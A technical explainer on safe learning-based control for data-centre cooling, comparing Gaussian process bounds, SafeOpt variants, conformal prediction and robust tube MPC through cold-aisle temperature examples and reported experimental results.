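$$\|f\|_k=\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,k(c_i,c_j)}$$

The norm $\|f\|_k$ measures how rough the function is. A gentle curve needs only a few small copies of the kernel, but a curve that rises and falls sharply within one length scale needs large positive and negative copies that nearly cancel, so its norm is large even if its values are modest. Assuming $\|f\|_k\le B$ therefore limits how much the function can vary between and beyond the measurements.

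For the cold aisle, we assume a default guess of 24 °C, a length scale of 10 percentage points, a noise size of 0.2 °C and $\delta=1\%$. If the norm is at most 5, then $\beta\approx9.25$, with 5 from the norm bound and 4.25 from the noise.

### Safe Bayesian optimization in practice

The best-known use of this bound is to tune a controller on the real plant without trying a dangerous setting. Bayesian optimization models an unknown performance function with a Gaussian process and uses the model to choose the next setting to try. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, adds a safety threshold $h$ that performance must never fall below. It starts from at least one setting that engineers know to be safe and then repeats four steps:

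1. Compute the lower bound $\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)$ for every setting.
2. Add to the safe set each setting that must lie above $h$, given the lower bound at a nearby safe setting and a limit on how steeply the function can fall.
3. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, try the most uncertain one.
4. Update the model with the result.

If $\beta$ is valid, every setting tried in the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

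Fiedler and colleagues reported that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4, because the proven values seemed too cautious to be useful. The proof holds only for a valid $\beta$, so these implementations have no guarantee.

To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With $\beta=2$, the true function left the band somewhere in 27% of cases on average. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the average conceals large differences. They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. Where the algorithm computed a proper $\beta$, they set $\delta$ to 1% and varied the assumed norm limit $B$:

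| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B=20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (slope limit only) | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

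The theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% for each function separately, so the average of 0.859% for $B=2.5$ does not show that the guarantee held. An operator has only one plant, and on the worst function the failure rate was 13 times what the operator would have been told. The constant $\beta=2$ was safe in 96% of runs overall, which may explain its good reputation in practice, but more than a quarter of the runs on the worst function failed.

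The correct RKHS norm removed the violations, but engineers have no way to look it up. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that gives a numerical upper bound from realistic engineering knowledge. Estimates from measured values tend to be too low, which is unsafe. Guessing high does not solve the problem, because more than two thirds of the runs with $B=20$ never started. An engineer would also struggle to judge whether 20 is high for a particular plant.

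Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, repeat the criticism for control engineers. They conclude that no one can currently ensure that an algorithm relying on a norm limit is safe in practice. Their experiments used synthetic functions, so the failure rates do not carry over to a cooling plant, but the norm limit is missing there too.

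### Slope limits and estimated norms

Fiedler and colleagues replace the norm with two quantities that engineers already use. One is a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how steeply the function can change. The other is a limit $E$ on the noise. Their algorithm, LoSBO, counts a setting $x$ as safe if some earlier trial at $x_t$, with result $y_t$, satisfies

$$y_t-E-L\,|x_t-x|\ge h$$

The true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t-E$, and the function can fall by at most $L|x_t-x|$ between $x_t$ and $x$, so its value at $x$ is at least $y_t-E-L|x_t-x|$. This guarantee is deterministic. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe setting to try next, but an error in it can no longer make an unsafe setting count as safe. This is set-membership reasoning again, with a slope limit in place of a linear model.

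If the cold-aisle temperature changes by at most 0.15 °C per percentage point of fan speed, the reading at 60% implies that the temperature at 40% is at most $25.0+0.2+0.15\times20=28.2$ °C.

LoSBO had no violations in the experiments and performed better than SafeOpt given the correct norm. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated each slope limit from the true function and added 10%, so the algorithm always received a valid limit. On a real plant, the limit has to come from physics or a detailed simulation, because measuring the steepest slope would mean operating in the unsafe region. In cooling, the steepest part may lie where data are missing. When air removes a fixed amount of heat, its temperature rise is inversely proportional to its flow, so its temperature changes 2.25 times as fast with flow at 40% as at 60%. A slope limit estimated from readings between 60 and 80% would therefore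 be too low at 40%.

A second group keeps the norm and estimates it from data. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) generate thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, and calculate the norm of each. Their upper limit on the true norm is the average of these norms plus a margin for the finite number of functions. In one example with a true norm of 1, the limit fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 1.71 after 50. The new assumption is that the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such functions. They acknowledge that this can fail, especially when the true function is very rough and there are few measurements.

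*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) proves safety for the complete algorithm under a different assumption, that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. If so, a limit near the top of the generated norms will probably exceed the true norm. At the paper's settings, the limit is high enough with 90% probability, so the guaranteed probability of safety for a whole run is $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89%. This guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

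In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for 2. But the test functions were random sums of kernel copies, much like the ones the algorithm generates, so the test favored the assumption. A cooling plant's dynamics are not generated this way. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. They also object that Lipschitz constants are usually unknown and about as hard to estimate as norms.

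Both objections are fair, but the slope limit is easier to check. An engineer can use airflow and heat load to judge whether 0.15 °C per percentage point is reasonable, but would find it much harder to judge whether a server hall resembles a random sum of kernels. When a slope limit can be derived from physics, it is the better choice for a safety case that other people have to review.

### Why disagreement is not a bound

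Neural networks usually come with neither a norm limit nor a slope limit that is small enough to use. The common substitute is an ensemble, and Google's chiller controllers use one too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formulas for $M$ models $\hat f_1,\dots,\hat f_M$:

$$\mu(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat f_m(x),\qquad u(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|\hat f_m(x)-\mu(x)\|^2$$

The disagreement $u$ measures how far the models are from one another. It is calculated without the true value, so it can be small even when the error, the distance between the models' mean and the truth, is large. Models with the same structure, trained on the same data, can all make the same mistake. In the cold-aisle example, three straight lines fitted to different pairs of readings differ by only 0.6 °C at 40%, but if the real relationship bends upward at low fan speed, none of them captures the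 bend.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compares model disagreement with prediction error in a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The published method trains policies inside the simulator and subtracts the disagreement of five models from the reward. Over predictions of up to 100 steps, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, where 1 would be a perfect match, but it was far too small as an estimate of the error's size. If the errors were Gaussian and the spread correct, 68% of true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6% did at 100 steps.

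Singh found several causes of the ensemble's overconfidence. After a single step, before errors could accumulate, the squared error was already 174 times what the spread of the predictions implied. The five models also shared 89% of their parameters, so their predictions could differ only in how they used the information that the shared part carried. And the software fed the average prediction back to all five models at every step, which kept them from drifting apart as the real error grew. Letting each model continue from its own predictions raised the coverage from 4.6% to 33%. Ensembles of three separately trained models, also run this way, reached 48% on unseen data but were still overconfident.

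These figures come from one robot with one gait, and Singh did not test how the errors affect a policy. The shared network and averaged predictions are also design choices that others can avoid. But even the ranking may not hold in unfamiliar conditions, when an operator most needs the warning. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 when the actions resembled those in the training data, but only 0.027 when the actions were random.

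Some safety methods still depend on a threshold for ensemble disagreement. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses its learned model only where the ensemble is sufficiently certain, and it sets the thresholds heuristically. The constant $\beta$ in SafeOpt has the same weakness.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives an interval the right size by checking the model against measurements it has not seen. First, engineers train a model $\mu$ and leave it unchanged. They then take $n$ new measurements and calculate a score for each, such as the absolute error $s_i=|y_i-\mu(x_i)|$. They sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom. For the next measurement,

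$$\Pr\big(|y-\mu(x)|\le\hat q\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) states the general version, which works with any score. The method makes no assumptions about smoothness, noise or the quality of the model, but a poor model gets a wide interval.

The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the $n$ old scores and the new one is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions in the ranking, and the formula follows by counting positions. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable.

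The number of measurements limits how high an interval's level can be. A 90% interval needs at least 9 measurements, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With the three cold-aisle readings, the highest level that gives a finite interval is 75%.

The limit becomes severe for a plant that runs all year. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) calibrate a robot's learned model for robust planning and, like Lu and colleagues, divide the allowed failure probability $\delta$ evenly over the $T$ steps, so that each step gets $\delta/T$. For a year of five-minute steps with $\delta=1\%$, the same division requires about 10.5 million calibration measurements, or 100 years of data at one measurement every five minutes.

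The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, so it is not guaranteed for the particular set an operator has. An unlucky set produces an interval that is too narrow, and the controller keeps using it until someone recalibrates.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption in control. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, note that the states along a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Measurements from July and January are not exchangeable either. The controller adds to the problem by favoring actions that the model overrates. Adjusting a safety threshold to the calibrated errors can also break exchangeability. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles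 of Safety Filters* (2025) reports that the adjusted threshold leads the system to different states from those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues still have to assume exchangeability, but they make it more plausible by collecting calibration data from varied, representative runs.

Much of the 2026 work combines the two ideas, using a learned uncertainty estimate to set the shape of the interval and conformal calibration to set its size. The score is the error divided by the predicted spread, rather than the error alone, so the interval is wider where the predicted spread is larger. Nath and colleagues do this with a learned covariance matrix. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) adapts the calibration to a robot's camera images, because the size of the error usually varies with the situation.

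Singh tried the same repair on the robot ensemble. No single correction factor worked, because the spread was 6.6 times too small after one step and 42 times too small after 368. Singh therefore calculated a separate factor for each prediction length from nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. This restored the coverage at one standard deviation. At two, coverage after 100 steps was 84% instead of the correct 95%, because very large errors were more common than a Gaussian predicts. The repair was therefore weakest on the rare large errors, which are the ones that matter for a safety limit. On episodes the model had never seen, the correction met its target in only 72 of 180 test cases. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking coverage at each prediction length instead of one step ahead on average.

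For data that drift, adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability and corrects the interval as it goes. After each step it updates the working error rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\eta$ the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ equals 1 if the last value fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval, and a run of hits slowly narrows it again. Huriot and colleagues use this to decide when a safety filter should take over from the main policy, and they restate the theorem behind it. After $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

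$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{T\eta}$$

This holds for any sequence of data, however much the plant changes, but it limits only the long-run average. With $\alpha$, $\alpha_1$ and $\eta$ all at 1%, a controller with five-minute steps may miss up to 1,151 times in a year, or for about 96 hours. Many of those misses could fall in one heat wave, when the old intervals are too narrow and each correction comes only after a miss. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee.

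*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) uses a related method to do safe Bayesian optimization without the norm limit or any other assumption about the shape of the safety function. The user must instead accept a chosen share of unsafe trials, which can be small but not zero. The method is therefore unsuitable for tests in which a violation would shut down a server hall, though it suits those in which a violation only loses an afternoon's work.

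### Near the data and away from them

The table gives the range of cold-aisle temperatures that each method allows in the example. The ensemble consists of the three lines through pairs of readings. The conformal interval uses a line fixed before the readings were taken, which predicts 24.0 °C at 70% fan speed and 0.9 °C less for each 10-point increase.

| Method | Assumption | At 65% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
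| Set membership | straight line, noise within 0.2 °C | 24.35–24.70 °C | 26.2–27.4 °C |
| Slope limit | at most 0.15 °C per point, noise within 0.2 °C | 24.05–24.95 °C | 21.8–28.2 °C |
| Gaussian process, $\beta=9.25$ | norm at most 5 | 22.6–26.6 °C | 15.0–33.3 °C |
| Gaussian process, $\beta=2$ | none that supports a proof | 24.2–25.0 °C | 22.2–26.1 °C |
| Ensemble | none that supports a proof | 24.40–24.55 °C | 26.4–27.0 °C |
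| Conformal, 75% | new case exchangeable with the three readings | 24.35–24.55 °C | 26.6–26.8 °C |

At a fan speed of 65% the methods largely agree, although after three readings the proven Gaussian process band is so wide that it is of little use. At 40% the ranges depend almost entirely on the assumptions. The conformal interval does not widen, because its score ignores the distance from the data. Its guarantee does not apply there either, because a fan speed of 40% is clearly not exchangeable with readings from 60 to 80%. The Gaussian process prediction returns towards its default guess of 24 °C, so its band with $\beta=2$ excludes even the straight-line prediction of 26.7 °C.

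Suppose the aisle would reach 28 °C at 40% fan speed because the curve bends upward. Only the slope limit and the proven Gaussian process band contain that value. The straight-line set does not, but its upper end of 27.4 °C would still stop a cautious controller from choosing 40%. The other three ranges end at or below 27 °C, so a controller that relied on any of them would slow the fans to 40% and overheat the aisle by a degree.

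## Robust model predictive control with a learned model

Given a bound on a learned model's error, robust model predictive control leaves room for that error by planning with stricter limits than the real ones. If the margin is large enough, the plant stays within the real limits even when every prediction is as wrong as the bound allows.

The method starts from ordinary planning with a nominal model. At each step the controller measures the state $x_t$ and solves

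$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(z_i,v_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_0=x_t,\quad z_{i+1}=Az_i+Bv_i,\quad z_i\in\mathcal{X},\quad v_i\in\mathcal{V}$$

Here $z_i$ is the planned state $i$ steps ahead, $v_i$ the planned action, $\ell$ a cost such as energy use, and $N$ the horizon (the number of steps in the plan). The sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ contain the permitted states and actions.

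The limits in this problem apply only to the predicted state. If the optimal plan keeps a cold aisle's predicted temperature exactly at its 27 °C limit, and the model predicts too low as often as too high, the actual temperature will exceed the limit about half the time.

### A tube around the plan

Let $e=x-z$ be the difference between the real and the planned temperature. In each five-minute step, model inaccuracies and unforeseen changes in load or weather add an error $w$ of at most 0.5 °C. If nothing corrected these errors, they could total 6 °C after an hour, so a plan for that hour would have to end below 21 °C.

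The controller therefore plans to correct deviations as they appear. It applies the action

$$u=v+K(x-z)$$

where $K$ is a fixed gain, so an aisle that is warmer than planned gets more cooling than planned. For a linear plant, the deviation one step later is $e^+=(A+BK)e+w$. If the correction removes half of the deviation at each step, this becomes

$$e^+=0.5\,e+w,\qquad |w|\le 0.5$$

A deviation of at most 1.0 °C can then never grow beyond 1.0 °C, because $0.5\times1.0+0.5=1.0$. The band of 1.0 °C on either side of the plan is called a tube, and the real temperature stays inside it as long as the errors stay within their bound. The controller can therefore keep the real temperature below 27 °C by keeping the plan below 26 °C.

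Control engineers call this step constraint tightening. In general it replaces the limits in the planning problem with

$$z_i\in\mathcal{X}\ominus\mathcal{E},\qquad v_i\in\mathcal{V}\ominus K\mathcal{E}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible deviations. The symbol $\ominus$ keeps only those points that stay within the limit whichever deviation occurs. The action limits shrink too, because corrections need spare capacity. In the example the largest correction has to cool the aisle by an extra 0.5 °C in one step. A plan that already runs the fans at full speed breaks the tightened limit even if its predicted temperature is fine.

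The bound on $w$ has to cover the error of the learned model as well as outside disturbances. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, show how to combine the two for a linear model. If the estimated matrices are wrong by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, the total error in one step is

$$\tilde w=\Delta_A x+\Delta_B u+w$$

This error depends on the state and the action, so designers take its largest value over all the states and actions the limits permit. Wider limits therefore require a wider tube. Suppose the effect of fan speed is uncertain by 0.01 °C per percentage point. Fans that stay within 10 points of their usual speed add 0.1 °C to the error bound, while fans that may move 40 points add 0.4 °C.

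### Keeping a safe plan available

As Schoellig and colleagues note, meeting the limits at one moment does not guarantee that the plant can meet them later. For example, a plan might respect every limit but end at 26 °C with the fans at minimum speed, just as the server load rises. If the aisle warms by 0.6 °C per step and the fans need two steps to speed up, the temperature will reach 27.2 °C, above the limit, whatever the controller does.

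Robust MPC therefore requires the plan to end in an invariant set, with the same allowance for deviations. From any state in this set, a simple rule can keep the plant within its limits forever, despite any error within the bound. In the cooling example, the set would include a state with the aisle at 26 °C only if the fans were already running fast.

This terminal condition makes it possible to prove recursive feasibility, meaning that a safe plan now implies a safe plan at the next step. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, prove it for a tube that starts afresh from each measurement. The possible deviation is then 0.5 °C after one step, 0.75 °C after two and 0.875 °C after three, and it approaches 1.0 °C. The planned temperature must stay below 26.5 °C at the first step, 26.25 °C at the second and 26.125 °C at the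 third, with the limit falling towards 26 °C. In the example, their proof runs as follows:

1. The controller has a safe plan and applies its first action. The planned temperature was at most 26.5 °C and the new error is at most 0.5 °C, so the aisle is at most 27 °C.
2. The controller drops the completed step and keeps the rest of the plan, including the corrections. These halve the new error at each step, so it shifts the old second step by at most 0.25 °C and the old third step by at most 0.125 °C.
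3. The old second step was at most 26.25 °C. It becomes the new first step at no more than 26.5 °C, which is the limit for a first step. In the same way, the old third step rises from 26.125 °C to at most 26.25 °C, the limit for a second step.
4. The shortened plan needs a new last step. Since it ends in the invariant set, the simple rule supplies one that stays there.

The shifted plan is safe for the next step, and the same argument applies at every later step. The optimizer may find a plan with a lower objective value, but safety does not depend on finding one. If the solver runs out of time, the controller can continue with the shifted plan.

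The argument holds only if there is a safe plan to start from, and there may be none. ASHRAE's recommended range of 18 to 27 °C is 9 °C wide, so a tube that extends more than 4.5 °C to each side does not fit. In the example, this happens once the bound on $w$ exceeds 2.25 °C. Aswani and colleagues also warn that the invariant set can be empty.

### What a learned bound is worth

The bound of 0.5 °C might be a cautious engineering estimate. Suppose a learned model predicts more accurately and its data support a bound of 0.2 °C. The tube then shrinks to 0.4 °C, and the plan may rise to 26.6 °C. The operator can run the air 0.6 °C warmer without changing any equipment or the official limit.

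If the learned bound is wrong and $w$ still reaches 0.5 °C, the protection fails quickly. With the plan at 26.6 °C, a run of such errors takes the aisle to 27.1 °C after one step and 27.35 °C after two, and then towards 27.6 °C. In general, if the true bound is $\bar w$ and the controller uses $\hat w$, the limit can fail by

$$\frac{\bar w-\hat w}{1-0.5}=2(\bar w-\hat w)$$

For every 0.1 °C by which the bound is too small, the aisle can therefore go 0.2 °C over the limit. If the correction removed only a tenth of the deviation per step, the factor would be 10 instead of 2.

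Learning improves performance here by shrinking the uncertainty set, so the guarantee depends on the evidence for the smaller set. The planned temperature stays at 26.6 °C even while the real aisle overheats, so the controller can detect the error only from measurements. It can calculate each $w$ by comparing the new temperature with its prediction, and a single value of 0.5 °C disproves a bound of 0.2 °C. It could then return to the wider tube, but in this example the first such value may coincide with the first violation.

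### One model for safety and one for cost

Aswani and colleagues avoid this risk by never shrinking the set. Their controller uses two models of the same plant. The safety model is linear and has a fixed error bound $\mathcal{W}$:

$$\bar x_{n+1}=A\bar x_n+Bu_n+d_n,\qquad d_n\in\mathcal{W}$$

The learned model replaces the unknown error with a correction $O_n$, which software updates from data while the plant runs:

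$$\tilde x_{n+1}=A\tilde x_n+Bu_n+O_n(\tilde x_n,u_n)$$

At each step, the optimizer searches for a sequence of actions and applies the same sequence to both models. It uses the learned model to calculate the objective and the safety model to check the tightened limits and the invariant set. The learned model therefore affects how plans are ranked but not which plans are permissible.

The proof of recursive feasibility does not use $O_n$, so it holds whether $O_n$ is a regression or a neural network, and even if $O_n$ is wrong. For example, if the learned model underestimates how much power the servers' own fans draw in warm air, the controller may plan for 26 °C when 24 °C would be cheaper. The error raises the operator's electricity bill, but the aisle stays below 27 °C.

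Aswani and colleagues give another reason for checking limits with the simpler model. If engineers know only that the correction lies in some set, the learned model could be wrong by as much as the original bound plus the largest correction. With corrections of up to 0.3 °C, the bound in the example would grow from 0.5 to 0.8 °C, and the plan would have to stay below 25.4 °C. This argument holds unless someone can prove a separate, tighter error bound for the learned model.

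A drawback of this separation is that no amount of data relaxes the limits. Aswani and colleagues prove that, if the data vary enough, the controller's actions converge to those of a controller that knows the true plant. But that controller plans under the same tightened limits, so in the cooling example its plans still level off below 26 °C. The condition on the data is also hard to meet in a plant that operators want to keep steady, and the paper leaves open how to design operation that meets it.

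Safety also still depends on $\mathcal{W}$. Aswani and colleagues suggest determining it from the errors left over from fitting the model, but those errors are weak evidence for conditions outside the data. In a simulation of a jet-engine compressor, they instead derived the bound from the known nonlinear equations, which are a better basis, and added a small margin for numerical error that they call subjectively chosen. Few operators have equations that reliable for a whole server hall. Sensor noise also belongs in $\mathcal{W}$, so a temperature sensor with an error of up to 0.1 °C would raise the bound from 0.5 to 0.6 °C and lower the ceiling for the plan to 25.8 °C.

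Two tests of the method took place in buildings. In a single room with ordinary home equipment, the controller estimated the heat from people, appliances and sunlight using only the thermostat's temperature readings. It used up to 30% less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler ones. In a seven-floor university building with offices, classrooms and an auditorium, a variant of the method saved an average of 1.5 MWh a day. These results show that the method works on real heating and cooling equipment, but they do not isolate the benefit of learning, because the room's existing thermostat had no predictive control. They also do not test the safety claim.

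In a test on a quadrotor helicopter, Aswani and colleagues deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it learned a false model, and the controller still kept the aircraft from crashing. In the compressor simulation, the controller reached its operating point faster than linear MPC and performed as well as MPC with the full nonlinear equations, but the second model made planning slower. Each plan took 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for linear MPC and 0.4 seconds for nonlinear MPC. The extra time would matter little in cooling, where the controller of Lazic and colleagues had 30 seconds for each plan.

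### Gaussian process bounds inside the plan

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, use the learned model for safety too, so their margin can shrink as data accumulate. They write the plant as

$$x_{t+1}=h(x_t,u_t)+g(x_t,u_t)$$

where $h$ is a prior model, for example from physics, and $g$ is its unknown error. A Gaussian process learns $g$, with the bound $\beta\sigma$ on its own error. This bound covers one step from a known state. After the first step of a plan the state is itself uncertain, so the next prediction has to start from a whole set of possible states.

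Koller and colleagues describe this set as an ellipsoid with center $p$ and shape matrix $Q$. From an ellipsoid that contains the present state, they calculate one that contains the next:

1. They predict the next state from the center, using the prior model plus the Gaussian process mean. This gives the new center.
2. They send the old ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the prior model with feedback, which changes its shape from $Q$ to $HQH^\top$, where $H=A+BK$. Good feedback makes it smaller.
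3. They add an error allowance to each state variable:

$$\beta\sigma+L_g\,l+\tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\,l^2$$

4. They enclose the result in a new ellipsoid.

In the allowance, $l$ is the greatest distance, in state and action together, from the center to any point of the old ellipsoid. The term $\beta\sigma$ covers the error of the Gaussian process at the center. $L_g$ bounds how steeply the unknown part can change away from the center, and $L_{\nabla h}$ bounds the curvature of the prior model, which the linear approximation ignores. Every approximation overestimates the set, so the ellipsoids are safe but often larger than necessary.

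A one-dimensional version shows how they grow. Take a linear prior model, let $r$ be half the width of the set, and let $c$ stand for the slope term:

$$r^+=(0.5+c)\,r+\beta\sigma$$

With $\beta\sigma=0.2$ °C and $c=0.2$, the half-width levels off at 0.67 °C. With $c=0.6$, it is 0.20 °C after one step, then 0.42, 0.66, 0.93 and 1.22 °C, and its growth accelerates. Feedback halves the set at each step, but uncertainty about the slope widens it by more than that. In that case, the planner must return the system to safety within a few steps or give up margin very quickly.

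Each plan has to end in a safe region where a backup controller can take over. Koller and colleagues cannot prove that the optimizer will always find such a plan (recursive feasibility), so their controller always keeps the last plan it found as a fallback. If the next search fails, the controller follows the remaining steps of that plan and then switches to the backup controller.

The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the whole operating time. If the true function lies within the Gaussian process band everywhere, every ellipsoid contains the real state. Because the guarantee depends on this one event, designers do not have to divide $\delta$ among the steps of a year. They do need a valid $\beta$, and therefore the norm limit, which engineers have no reliable way to find. They also need the backup controller and its safe region, which Koller and colleagues acknowledge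 are difficult to construct for general plants.

They tested the method in simulation on a pendulum that a weak motor keeps upright. The model started with 25 measurements from the safe region, and the controller then searched for informative states from which it could still return to that region. With a one-step horizon, it could go only one step outside the region and soon learned little more. A four-step horizon worked best. With five steps, the large uncertainty at the end of the plan slowed exploration, especially early on, when data were scarce.

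A later study, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, adds a real task. A cart had to travel along a rail while balancing a pole, and stop before the end of the rail. The controller made two plans that shared their first action. A short one of two steps guaranteed a way back to safety, and a longer one estimated performance. The comparison was with MPC that used approximate chance constraints and had no return plan:

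| Steps in the performance plan | Failed runs, chance constraints | Cost, chance constraints | Failed runs, with return plan | Cost, with return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

The cost measures how far the cart was from its goal, averaged over successful runs. With the longest plan, the return plan removed the failures and raised the cost by only about 7%. Koller and colleagues attribute the other controller's failures to two causes. Its short plans did not account for later consequences, and with long plans the solver sometimes found no solution, so the controller had no fallback. A terminal set and a stored plan address these problems.

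The experiments support the design more strongly than they support the theorem. Both studies set $\beta$ to 2 instead of the value the theory requires, and the same shortcut led to violations in Fiedler and colleagues' SafeOpt tests. In the pendulum test, the safe region was derived from the true behavior of the simulated plant, which an operator would not know. Each percentage in the table comes from 48 runs, and no failures in 48 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

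### Fixed and shrinking margins

In the design of Aswani and colleagues, an error in the learned model wastes energy, but only a wrong $\mathcal{W}$ can endanger the plant. Koller and colleagues use the learned model to set the margin, so a Gaussian process that underestimates its uncertainty can cause the plant to exceed the limit. In the 27 °C example, their approach could gain the extra 0.6 °C but also risks the overshoot.

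The margin of Koller and colleagues has the advantage of depending on the state and the action, so it can be narrow where data are plentiful and widen where they are scarce. A fixed $\mathcal{W}$ has to cover the worst error anywhere within the limits, so the controller must allow for that error everywhere. Their method also handles nonlinear plants directly, but their theory assumes that the plant has no outside disturbances, only measurement noise. In a server hall, each ellipsoid would need a further allowance for changes in load and weather, and learning the plant better would not reduce that allowance.

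For a limit that protects equipment from sudden failure, the fixed margin is the better choice because reviewers can examine one stated bound and the physical reasons for it. For a limit that protects long-term reliability, a learned margin may be worth the risk. In a server hall, a plan at 26.6 °C relies on the learned bound of 0.2 °C to stay below the recommended maximum of 27 °C. It also stays below 32 °C, the allowable maximum for equipment class A1, for every $w$ up to 2.7 °C, more than five times the cautious estimate. Guaranteeing the 32 °C limit uses no extra energy, but it requires enough spare cooling to correct errors that large.

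### Neural-network models and computing time

The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Koller and colleagues limited theirs to 150 points in the later study. Measurements taken every five minutes would reach that limit in half a day, and fitting a full year of them would take about 340 million times as much computation. Schoellig and colleagues describe faster solvers that simplify the derivatives in the planning problem. They also describe regression on fixed functions, for which computation grows only in proportion to the amount of data, but this regression can be overconfident if it uses the wrong functions.

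Neural networks handle large data sets and strongly nonlinear plants, but their uncertainty estimates are less reliable. Schoellig and colleagues review one approach that uses recurrent networks with a proven stability property, which ensures that two predictions starting from different states converge if they receive the same inputs. Old errors then fade, as in $e^+=0.5e+w$, and researchers have used this property to derive MPC with recursive feasibility. However, the property applies only to the network, so engineers still need a bound on the difference between the network and the plant.

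Nath and colleagues build tubes for a network that predicts the movements of robots from camera images. The network compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. No single number corresponds to a height or a distance, so the safety limit is a learned classifier with a calibrated threshold. Their planner chooses the feedback together with the plan, instead of fixing $K$ in advance. For each step, it calculates how an error at that step would affect every later step, and adds these effects to obtain the tube.

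In one simulated task, a gripper had to move a cube without rising above 9 cm. The planner with tubes respected the limit in 94% of runs, compared with 31% for the same planner without tubes. In a second simulated task, two arms moved a rope around an obstacle. Tubes raised the share of safe runs from 69% to 100%, while the share that reached the goal fell from 92% to 89%. The calculations ran on a graphics processor, and the tubes increased the time per plan by less than 10%, to 0.36 seconds for the cube and 0.65 seconds for the rope.

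Those are large safety improvements for little computation, but the guarantee is narrower than recursive feasibility because it covers only one planning horizon. The planning problem has no terminal invariant set to extend it. Nath and colleagues also assume that the error set at the real state fits inside the one they calculated for the planned state. Their test on physical robot arms used the planner without tubes.

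Differentiable predictive control avoids optimization during daily operation by training a neural-network policy in advance. Training simulates the plant model and adjusts the policy to reduce cost and violations. In operation, the controller only evaluates the network, which is much faster than solving a planning problem. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (Wu and Drgoňa, 2026) derives a deterministic guarantee for such policies from a finite number of training samples. The guarantee requires that the distance to the limit shrink by no more than a set fraction per step, and it assumes slope limits on the model, the safety function and the policy. In the paper's simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of samples grew.

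This could help fast plants and cheap control hardware more than cooling, where a controller has at least half a minute to plan. It also does not address model error, because Wu and Drgoňa treat the model as exact and include no disturbance. A policy trained this way for the cold aisle could run it close to 27 °C with a valid proof, but a model error of 0.5 °C would still overheat it.

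## Safety filters around a learned policy

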